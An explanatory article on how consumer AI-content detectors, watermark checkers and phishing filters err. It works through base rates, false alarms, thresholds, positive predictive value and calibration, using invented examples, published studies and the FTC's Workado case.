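# Base rates, false alarms and trust in consumer AI detection tools

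## What AI detection tools do and the errors they make

AI detection tools estimate whether a text, image, video or voice recording came from a generative AI system. Phishing filters and scam alerts are similar tools that estimate whether a message or website is meant to steal passwords or money. Teachers, editors and ordinary phone owners use these tools, many of which are free. A typical tool gives each item a score and uses it to sort the item into one of two categories, occasionally three. Every such tool sorts some items wrongly, and the two kinds of error hurt different people.

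Take an invented class of 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them and students wrote the other 900. A detector checks the whole class, with these results:

| | AI wrote it | A student wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 891 | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A flag is the detector's positive verdict, which here is "AI". The 9 flags on honest essays are false positives, or false alarms. The 10 AI essays that the detector didn't flag are false negatives, or misses. The detector correctly flagged the other 90 AI essays and correctly left the other 891 honest essays unflagged.

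This table gives four rates, and a lot of confusion about detectors comes from mistaking one for another. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written essays that the detector flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written essays that it flags, 9 out of 900, or 1%. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all essays that AI wrote, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, 90 out of 99, or about 91%.

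A student facing an accusation needs the PPV. Although the detector flagged only 1 in 100 honest essays, 1 in 11 of the essays it flagged was honest. The TPR and FPR come from the columns of the table, so they don't depend on how many AI essays the class contains. The PPV comes from the top row, which combines both columns, and by Bayes' rule it falls as AI essays get rarer.

Accuracy, the figure that vendors often advertise, is the share of all essays a tool classifies correctly, so it combines false alarms and missed AI essays in one number. In this class it is 98.1%, since 981 of the 1,000 essays were classified correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would score 90% here. Pangram, a widely used commercial tool, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" on its home page, *AI Detector*. A teacher can't work out from that number alone how many honest students the tool would flag.

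Many essays also don't fit cleanly into one column of the table. A student may, for example, write an essay and then ask a chatbot to fix the grammar. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector of the same name that treats such "polished" text as a subclass of AI text. An error rate is hard to interpret unless it comes with a definition of an error, because a school that bans chatbots would call a flag on that essay correct, while a school that allows grammar help would call it a false alarm.

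### Text detectors

The older way to score a text is to measure how predictable it is. The detector runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perplexity of 20 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as if each had been picked at random from 20 equally likely words. Language models tend to produce likely words, so the detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. According to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the original GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which perplexity varies across a text.

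DetectGPT, a research method from 2023, also makes small changes to the text and measures the probability again. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) explains that small changes tend to make a model's own output less probable, so DetectGPT labels a text as AI if the original is more probable than its altered versions. Binoculars, a later open-source detector, compares the probabilities that two language models give to the words in a text.

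These methods need no labelled examples of human and AI writing, which makes them cheap to build. But they are prone to false alarms because text from a language model's own training data is unusually predictable to the model, whoever wrote it. Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence as an example of a document that perplexity methods get wrong. The same thing may have happened to the science blogger Janelle Shane, according to the account of her case in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). In late 2022 she ran excerpts from her own 2019 book through several detectors, and one reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of text detectors, also found that with modern models the perplexity signal points in a counter-intuitive direction, so it is no longer safe to assume that predictable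 text is AI-written.

The leading commercial products now use trained classifiers, which are neural networks trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI" until they can tell the two apart. It is hard to make a network learn the right difference. If the AI examples were shorter than the human ones, or covered other topics, the network would learn to separate texts by length or topic instead.

Emi and Spero describe how Pangram deals with this. They started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to exclude AI text. For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt asked for a review of the same restaurant with the same star rating. They trained a first classifier on these pairs and ran it over the remaining human texts. They then generated mirrors for the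 texts it wrongly flagged, added both to the training data, and retrained, repeating this until the model stopped improving. They report that this cut the FPR on held-out human texts from 2.29% to 0.02%. Those texts mostly came from the same kinds of source as the training data, which is the easiest case for a trained classifier.

GPTZero has also moved to supervised deep learning. Adam and colleagues, most of them GPTZero staff, describe it as a supervised deep-learning system, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which used GPTZero as a benchmark, lists it as a deep neural classifier. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, still described it as relying on perplexity and burstiness, which appears to describe the old product.

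Users of AI detection tools paste in text or upload a file and get back a label, often with a percentage or a confidence level. GPTZero labels text Human, AI or Mixed, and also scores each sentence. Adam and colleagues added the Mixed label because "50% AI" could mean either that AI wrote half of the text or that there is an estimated 50% chance that AI wrote all of it.

### Image, video and voice detectors

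Artefact classifiers use the same method on other media. The network trains on real and generated examples and learns the traces that generators leave. These can be faint repeating patterns in an image's pixels, a seam where the new face meets the original head in a face-swap video, or an unnaturally smooth sound spectrum in a cloned voice. *DetectZoo* (2026), a research toolkit, covers detectors for text, audio and images together, which suggests the methods are similar. Pangram's image check, a consumer tool, accepts pictures of at least 512 by 512 pixels and gives anyone three free scans a day.

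The traces are often fainter than the damage done to an image as it is shared online, and compression, resizing or screenshots can erase them. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) judged an early OpenAI image detector fragile under some changes of this kind. They consider such detectors generally less reliable than tools that establish where a file came from. They build one of those tools at Google DeepMind, so they aren't neutral, but the weakness they describe is real.

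Google's SynthID is a watermarking system, which relies on the generator's owner to hide a signal in everything the generator produces. One neural network (the encoder) makes invisible changes to the finished image. A second network (the decoder) examines a suspect image and returns a score for whether the mark is present. The designers compare that score with scores from images known to carry the mark and images known to lack it, and the system can abstain when the result is unclear. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Text can also be watermarked. In one published scheme, the language model favours a secret set of "green" words, and a detector checks whether they appear more often than expected by chance.

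Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the check inside its Gemini app, lists three possible results: mark detected, no mark detected, or inconclusive. For video, the app also identifies the segments that contain AI elements. It also reads Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. These are stored as metadata and are easy to remove, often by accident.

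A watermark reader looks only for a particular mark, but most people use it to find out whether an image is fake. An AI image from a generator that adds no mark will pass, which is a miss for those users even though the decoder worked correctly. The help page overstates what a negative result shows. It tells users that if the app finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not make the image, but further down it says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. A positive result doesn't always mean that AI made the whole image, because a real photograph can carry the mark if AI only retouched the background. Deliberate attacks add errors in both directions. Gowal and colleagues plan for people who remove a mark to hide an image's origin and for people who forge one to discredit a genuine picture.

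The result also depends on which detection tool a person uses. On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. The Gemini app recognises only content from Google's own tools, according to Google's help page. OpenAI's checker for images and audio covers only content from OpenAI. An image from ChatGPT could therefore be flagged by one of these tools and not by another.

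### Phishing filters

Phishing filters look for fraud, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Their simplest part is a blocklist, a list of web addresses known to be fraudulent. Chrome's Safe Browsing feature compares the pages a user opens with Google's list and shows a full-screen warning when it finds a match. This check involves hardly any scoring, since an address is either on the list or not. A blocklist seldom flags an honest site, but it misses fraudulent sites that nobody has found yet, and phishers change addresses often.

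Message classifiers cover part of that gap. They score each message using the sender's address, the links, the wording and technical evidence about whether the mail really came from the domain it names. Gmail moves suspicious mail to the spam folder or puts a warning banner above it. When a false alarm sends a genuine message to the spam folder, the user may never learn that it arrived.

### Tools that people consult and tools that interrupt

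People use Pangram, GPTZero or the SynthID website to check a single item they already suspect is AI-generated. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Google's watermark check is also available through Lens, Circle to Search and Gemini in Chrome, but users still have to request it. Safe Browsing and Gmail's filter, by contrast, check everything that comes through automatically, and users notice them only when they flag or block something.

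This changes the base rate. Suppose the teacher of the invented class checks only the 100 essays that struck her as odd, and AI wrote 50 of them. With the same TPR and FPR, the detector would flag 45 AI essays and, on average, 0.5 honest ones. The PPV rises from 91% to about 99% with the same detector, because the teacher used her own judgement to filter out many honest essays before running the check.

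That favourable case assumes that the teacher and the detector make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors pick up on frequent em dashes, the word "delve" and ideas in groups of three. Suspicious readers look for the same habits. If an honest student writes that way, those habits prompt both the teacher's doubt and the detector's flag, and the FPR among the essays she picks out will be higher than 1%.

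A detector's result can depend on how much of a text the user submits. In July 2026, the essayist deBoer (2026) described in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* how an accuser had run a section of about 300 words from one of deBoer's old posts through Pangram, which rated it 100% AI with high confidence. deBoer, who says he wrote every word himself, then entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. An accuser who tests passage after passage raises the chance of a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, twenty human-written passages give about an 18% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent.

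Always-on tools produce most of the repeated false alarms because they check so much. Someone who checks 20 genuine pictures a year with a tool that has a 1% FPR can expect one false alarm every five years. Someone whose email filter has a 0.1% FPR and checks 50 genuine emails a day can expect about 18 a year, roughly ninety times as many, even though the filter's FPR is a tenth as high.

The same detector can be used for occasional checks or run all the time. A text classifier that a teacher opens twice a term becomes an always-on tool when a school runs it on every submission, and the relevant base rate is then that of the whole class. Pangram already advertises a Gmail integration, and OpenAI lets other companies build its watermark check into their own products. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run on most content shared on the web, in search engines and on social media, without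 anyone requesting a check.

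## How a score becomes a verdict

A detector's score s usually lies between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like AI output. The detector flags an item if s is at least a threshold t. The vendor normally picks t, but customers with access to the raw scores can pick their own.

Both error rates depend on that choice. FPR(t) is the share of human-written texts that score t or more. FNR(t), the false negative rate, is the share of AI-written texts that score below t. Suppose a detector has scored twenty invented essays:

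| Author | Scores |
|---|---|
| Students (10 essays) | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.86 |
| AI (10 essays) | 0.35, 0.63, 0.71, 0.79, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 |

Four possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold t | FPR(t) | FNR(t) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 75% |

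Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. At 0.3, the detector catches every AI essay but also flags four of the ten student essays. At 0.9, it flags no student essays but misses half of the AI essays. No threshold avoids both errors, because one student essay scored 0.86, higher than four of the AI essays.

### What the summary metrics hide

Accuracy depends heavily on what is in the test set. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested nine commercial tools on 232 political images from social media. Because 86% of the images were fake, a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%, and five of the nine tools scored lower. (The paper also gives a count of 214 fake and 18 real images, which would put the program at 92%.) Where fakes are rare, a program that flags nothing scores well, as in the invented class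 of 1,000 essays. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that realistic collections may hold less than one deepfake per million real videos.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of AI items or on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the invented example, pairing each AI essay with each student essay gives 100 pairs. The AI essay scores higher in 94 of them, so the AUROC is 0.94. But users get verdicts, which require a threshold. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Hive Moderation had an AUROC of 0.94 but classified only 84% of images correctly, fewer than the "always fake" program. Incode was 91% accurate on the images it accepted, despite an AUROC of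 0.53, close to chance.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when false alarms must be rare. Imagine that 2% of human texts score higher than every AI text and the other 98% score lower. The AUROC is 0.98, yet any threshold that catches even one AI text also flags that 2% of human texts. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, warns that a detector can keep a fair AUROC while catching almost nothing at an FPR of 1%. Its main metric is therefore the TPR at that FPR.

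Work on fake voices and images often reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FPR and FNR are equal. For the invented essays it is 10%, at a threshold of 0.6. Finding that threshold requires the right answers for the test set, which nobody has in real use. *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes an image detector with an equal error rate of 2.1% on data like its training data and 22.5% on images from several other sources. Getting even the 22.5% requires resetting the threshold perfectly for the new images. At any other threshold, at least one of the two error rates would be that high or higher.

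Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR, and researchers often choose the threshold that makes it largest. This treats a percentage point of missed AI essays as being as bad as a percentage point of falsely accused students, which few schools would accept. Tuning the threshold on the same texts used for the test also makes the detector look more accurate than it is. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago audit, tuned its thresholds this way, separately for each genre. With those thresholds, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.4% of the text by Claude Opus 4 in any genre, but with a fixed threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% overall. *READER* (2026) also tuned rival detectors on its test set, and describes the results as the best those detectors could achieve.

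### The policy cap

A school that worries mainly about false accusations can instead start by choosing the highest FPR it will tolerate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on human-written texts and compares how much AI text each detector catches. A cap of 1%, for example, lets the school compare products even though a score of 0.7 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another. If the cap allowed no flags among the ten invented students, the threshold would have to be above 0.86, and the detector would catch at most six of the ten AI essays.

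A small change in the cap on false alarms can greatly change how many AI passages a detector misses. In the Chicago audit, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages at a cap of 1%, depending on which model wrote them, but missed all of them at a cap of 0.5%. The likely reason is that it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, since it flagged the same 0.71% of human passages at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9. It could therefore meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

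Very strict FPR caps are also hard to check. Jabarian and Imas had 1,992 human passages, so their strictest cap, 0.01%, allowed only 0.2 false alarms. Even a detector with no false alarms on those passages could have a true FPR of up to about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold that keeps false alarms below a set rate on one kind of text may not do so on another. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set the thresholds of eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of 2,000 human texts, then applied the same thresholds to a different benchmark, where the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%.

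Sometimes a detector's scores merely shift in a new domain. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a detector that still separated human from AI text very well in a new domain, although its default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong. A new threshold can fix that, but it can't help when the scores of human and AI texts overlap more, as they sometimes also do. In *Detecting the Machine*, AUROC fell by 5 to 30 points when detectors trained on one collection of texts were tested on another.

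Ordinary processing can cause false alarms too. Video-call software often removes background noise, and *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) warns that a sensitive voice detector may mistake the traces this leaves for signs of a fake.

The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold using local material. A school can cap false alarms with human-written texts alone, such as essays from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, though it has to assume that students still write much as they did then. This is harder for images and videos. Lin and colleagues point out that people use a detector because they don't know what is real, and that the mix of fakes keeps changing, so a carefully tuned threshold may soon be out of date.

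### Text length

A threshold can be wrong for a text simply because of the text's length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) starts from a simple model of a detector that scores a text by averaging a number it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over many, so the scores of short human texts are more spread out and more of them exceed the threshold.

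Suppose the threshold gives an FPR of 1% at a length of n₀ tokens. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. The standard deviation grows as the text gets shorter, in proportion to 1/√n, so at a length of n tokens

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At half the original length the threshold is only 1.64 standard deviations above the average, and the FPR is 5.0%. At a quarter of the length it is 1.16 standard deviations above, and the FPR is 12.2%.

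The formula assumes that the average human score stays the same at every length. Janga and Zhan tested this on passages of 10 to 200 tokens from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and for Binoculars it did. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of human passages at 10 tokens, somewhat below the 36% the formula predicts.

For log-likelihood, a simple measure of how predictable a text is, the same procedure had the opposite effect, giving an FPR of only 1.0% at 10 tokens. A low score counts as human, and the average human score had dropped from −3.46 to −5.48, presumably because a language model has little context for predicting the first few words. Short AI passages scored low for the same reason, so the detector could hardly distinguish them from human ones. Even with a threshold chosen for 10-token passages, it flagged 3.7% of the AI passages and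 4.8% of the human ones.

Janga and Zhan's remedy for the false alarms is to calibrate separately for each length. They take m human passages of the same length as the new one and count how many score at least as high as it does. If that number is k, they calculate

p = (1 + k) / (m + 1)

and flag the passage if p is at or below the target, say 5%. This keeps the FPR at or below the target on average, provided the new passage comes from the same mix of writing as the calibration passages. In 300 random splits of the data, the average FPR was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector at every length. The method needs a reasonable supply of human text: with fewer than 99 passages, p can never get as low as 1%.

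A detector with the right FPR is still of little use if it catches almost no AI text. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that the detector abstains from a verdict at text lengths where its TPR is clearly below a chosen floor. With a floor of 80%, all three detectors they tested abstained at every length. The highest TPR was 59%, for Binoculars at 200 tokens. They estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%.

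Calibrating by length doesn't correct for differences between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold for the whole mix of texts flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of human news passages. The study leaves out trained classifiers such as Pangram, whose scores aren't necessarily averages over tokens. Its formula therefore can't explain why Pangram gave opposite verdicts on deBoer's whole essay and on a section of it.

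### Mixed verdicts

A third verdict makes the errors harder to count. Suppose a detector that can answer "Human", "Mixed" or "AI" checks 200 invented essays:

| Verdict | Human wrote it | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 95 | 5 |
| Mixed | 4 | 15 |
| AI | 1 | 80 |

If "Mixed" counts as a flag, the FPR is 5%, the FNR is 5% and the accuracy is 95%. If it doesn't, the FPR falls to 1%, but the FNR rises to 20% and the accuracy drops to 89.5%. Leaving out the "Mixed" essays gives the highest accuracy, 96.7%. A vendor could advertise an FPR of 1% next to an FNR of 5%, though no single way of counting gives both.

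When a detector abstains or refuses an item, the effect is the same as leaving that item out. Incode, for example, rejects images in which it finds no face or only a very small one, so Lin and colleagues could calculate its accuracy only on the images it accepted. "Mixed" is the right answer for essays that a student and a chatbot wrote together, but the table has no column that counts it as correct.

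### What "99% accurate" can mean

Two detectors can both be 99% accurate on a test set that is half human and half AI, yet wrongly flag very different numbers of honest essays. One might have a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 1.9%, while the other has those rates swapped. Among 900 honest essays, the first would flag about one and the second about 17. The advertised accuracy may also come from a threshold tuned on the test set, or from material quite unlike the buyer's. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65%.

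The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, acted on such a claim in 2025. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell AI text from human text with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a freely available model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. It relied on the students' published test results for academic text and did not test the model on the marketing copy and other everyday text that its customers submitted.

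The students Sivesind and Winje report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that this model was 98.2% accurate on research abstracts, that it caught 99.7% of the AI abstracts, and that 96.8% of its flags were correct. If half of the test abstracts were human-written, these figures imply an FPR of about 3.3% and an FNR of 0.3%. Even on the kind of text the model was made for, nearly all of its errors were false alarms, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

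According to the complaint, the model was at most 74.5% accurate on non-academic text and caught only 53.2% of the AI text. The FTC confused these two rates in its April 2025 announcement of the proposed settlement, giving the 53% true positive rate as the "accuracy rate". It also quoted one of its officials saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would catch half of the AI text and also flag half of the human text, for an accuracy of about 50%.

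The commissioners approved the final order 3–0, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 21, 2025, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep the records behind that evidence, including the share of human and AI items in the test data, the counts of right and wrong verdicts, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use.

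A buyer would need those details to make sense of an accuracy figure, but the order doesn't require Workado to publish them. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence on the company's web pages, but the final order doesn't include it. The FTC also turned down requests from the advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center and Center for AI and Digital Policy to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing.

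## What a flag means at a given base rate

In the hypothetical class of 1,000 essays, where AI wrote 10%, about 91% of the flags were correct. A formula gives this share, called the positive predictive value (PPV), for any other base rate.

Take N essays and let π be the base rate. The detector flags a share TPR of the πN AI essays and a share FPR of the (1 − π)N honest ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

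PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. The probability that an unflagged essay is honest follows in the same way:

P(honest | no flag) = (1 − π) × (1 − FPR) / ((1 − π) × (1 − FPR) + π × FNR)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, 10,000 essays give these results:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | AI essays missed | Chance that an unflagged essay is honest |
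|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 100 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 500 | 90.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. The last column looks best where AI essays are rare, but little of that is due to the detector, because at a base rate of 0.1%, 99.9% of the essays are honest before anyone checks them. At 50%, the school learns much more from a clean result, yet about 1 in 11 unflagged essays is still AI-written.

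The PPV also falls if the FPR rises on unfamiliar material. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the threshold of an open Pangram model to give a 1% FPR on benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, which they treated as human-written, the model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. At a base rate of 10% and a TPR of 90%, those rates would lower the PPV from 91% to 69% for English-only pages and 26% for bilingual ones.

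### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The left side is the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written, and π / (1 − π) is the odds before the check. The last factor, TPR / FPR, is the likelihood ratio, which is 90 for this detector. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, which is a probability of 48%.

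A clean result instead multiplies the odds by FNR / (1 − FPR), which is about 0.1 here. A detector that flags AI and human texts equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags carry no information. Some detectors come close to a ratio of 1. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on the same human-written academic texts and found FPRs from under 1% to nearly 100%.

Many products report a percentage, such as "98% AI", as well as a flag. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that even when the percentage is meant as a probability, it holds only for a certain mix of texts. Suppose the vendor calibrated it on a collection that was half AI-written, and 98% of the texts with this score were AI-written. The prior odds were even and the odds given the score are 49 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 49. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, an essay with the same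 score would have an 84% chance of being AI-written. At a base rate of 1%, the chance would be 33%. Schnell adds that no score can justify complete certainty unless a human could not possibly have written the text.

### Why false alarms limit a detector of rare things

Intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in, had this problem long before AI detectors existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records.

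Suppose the system catches every intrusion. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are correct, but with an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, and the higher FPR produces about 100 false alarms for every two real ones. The detection rate matters much less. With the lower FPR, 58% of alarms would still be correct if the system caught only 70% of intrusions.

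The likelihood ratio explains the difference. If a detector already catches 90% of its targets, raising its TPR can increase the ratio by at most a ninth, because the TPR can't exceed 100%. Lowering its FPR can increase the ratio by a factor of ten or a thousand. At the 0.1% base rate in the table above, a perfect TPR would raise the PPV from 8% to 9%, while an FPR of 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

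Axelsson concluded that how well an intrusion detector suppresses false alarms limits its performance more than how well it recognises intrusions. He recommended judging the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions a site expects. In published test results, several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times his requirement, though a few came close to meeting it.

He assumed the base rate and said future work should measure it. His argument also concerns only how far to trust an alarm. A system that hardly ever raises one can have an excellent PPV and still miss most intrusions. The argument weakens as the target becomes more common. At a base rate of 50%, the detector in the table misses 500 AI essays and wrongly flags only 50 honest ones, so a school might gain more from a higher TPR than from fewer false alarms.

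### How people judge these numbers

People often answer such questions as if the base rate didn't matter, an error known as base-rate neglect. In the standard example, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% probability of having cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a study by Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put that probability between 70% and 80%.

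Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people did better when the problem used natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts from a single group. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the only arithmetic left is one addition and one division.

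Sixty students in Salzburg worked through 15 problems of this kind. They reasoned correctly in 16% of their answers when the problem gave percentages and in 46% when it gave counts. With percentages, 23% of the answers were within five points of the test's detection rate. A teacher makes the same mistake by taking "catches 90% of AI essays" to mean that a flagged essay is 90% likely to be AI. Other students considered the base rate but ignored the false alarms.

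Natural frequencies have also helped doctors. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 8% of physicians came close to the right answer on a mammography problem when it was given in probabilities, compared with 46% when it was given in frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course that taught 160 gynaecologists to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. The share who could work out what a positive mammogram meant rose from 21% before the course to 87% after it.

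But counts alone don't help most people. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants solved Bayesian reasoning problems stated in natural frequencies, or counts, and 4% solved them when stated in probabilities. In the paper's own experiment, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. A vendor that wants users to understand its flags would do better to print the final count, such as "of 189 flagged essays, 99 were honest", than to leave the arithmetic to them.

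### When a test finds no false alarms

In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, but their true FPRs could still be above zero. If a detector's FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent passages is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n passages without a false alarm, the upper 95% confidence limit for the FPR is about 3/n.

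Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. For 495 passages, the upper limit on the FPR is 0.6%. At a base rate of 1% and a TPR of 90%, a detector with that FPR would raise 90 correct flags and 60 false ones per 10,000 items. A perfect score on 495 passages is therefore compatible with 40% of flags being false. At a base rate of 10%, about 6% of flags would be false.

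The true FPR may be far below the limit. However, the rule assumes that the passages are independent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they are not fully independent, because it took five from each of 99 authors. In the extreme case, where the detector always treats an author's five passages alike, the test amounts to 99 independent trials and the limit rises to 3%.

Only a larger test can establish a much lower FPR. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, for an FPR of 0.01%, with an upper limit of about 0.03% at the same confidence level. Even at a base rate of 0.1%, 90% of flags would be correct with an FPR of 0.01% and a TPR of 90%.

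### Several essays from one person

The risk of a false flag grows with the number of essays, just as it does with the number of passages. At an FPR of 1%, a student who submits five honest essays has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of at least one flag if the errors are independent.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme that asks for five essays. They treated all flags from before ChatGPT as false. In 2021, GPTZero's loosest setting, which counts "Mixed" verdicts and any level of confidence, flagged 1.0% of essays and 4.7% of applicants, very close to what we would expect if false flags were independent across an applicant's essays. In 2022 it flagged 1.6% of essays and 6.8% of applicants, where independence would give 7.7%, so the false flags were slightly more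 concentrated on the same people that year.

Concentrated errors affect fewer honest people, but each of them gets more flags. A school might decide to act only when the detector flags at least two of a student's five essays. If errors were independent, that rule would reduce the share of honest students who face an accusation from 4.9% to 0.1%. But it wouldn't protect a student whose normal style sets off the detector every time.

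If a school checks five essays per student and acts on a single flag, its evidence is weaker than the essay-level error rates suggest. Suppose 10% of students let AI write all five essays. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would flag nearly all of these students at least once, but also 4.9% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 20, and the probability that a flagged student used AI is 69%, compared with 91% if the school checked only one essay per student.

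### A second detector

A second detector can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose both have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent. Their likelihood ratios of 90 then multiply to 8,100 when both flag an item. At a base rate of 0.1%, this raises the PPV from 8% to 89%. Requiring both flags also misses more AI items, since both detectors flag only 81% of them.

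If the errors overlap, the second flag multiplies the odds by a smaller number:

P(second flags | AI item that the first flagged) / P(second flags | human item that the first flagged)

For example, the second detector might flag 95% of the AI items that the first one caught, but also 30% of the human items that the first one wrongly flagged. Its flag then multiplies the odds by about 3 rather than 90, and the PPV at a base rate of 0.1% is only 22%.

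Detectors that work in different ways can make nearly independent errors. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But this total combines many kinds of page, and the two detectors tend to err on different kinds, so their errors could still be correlated within each kind.

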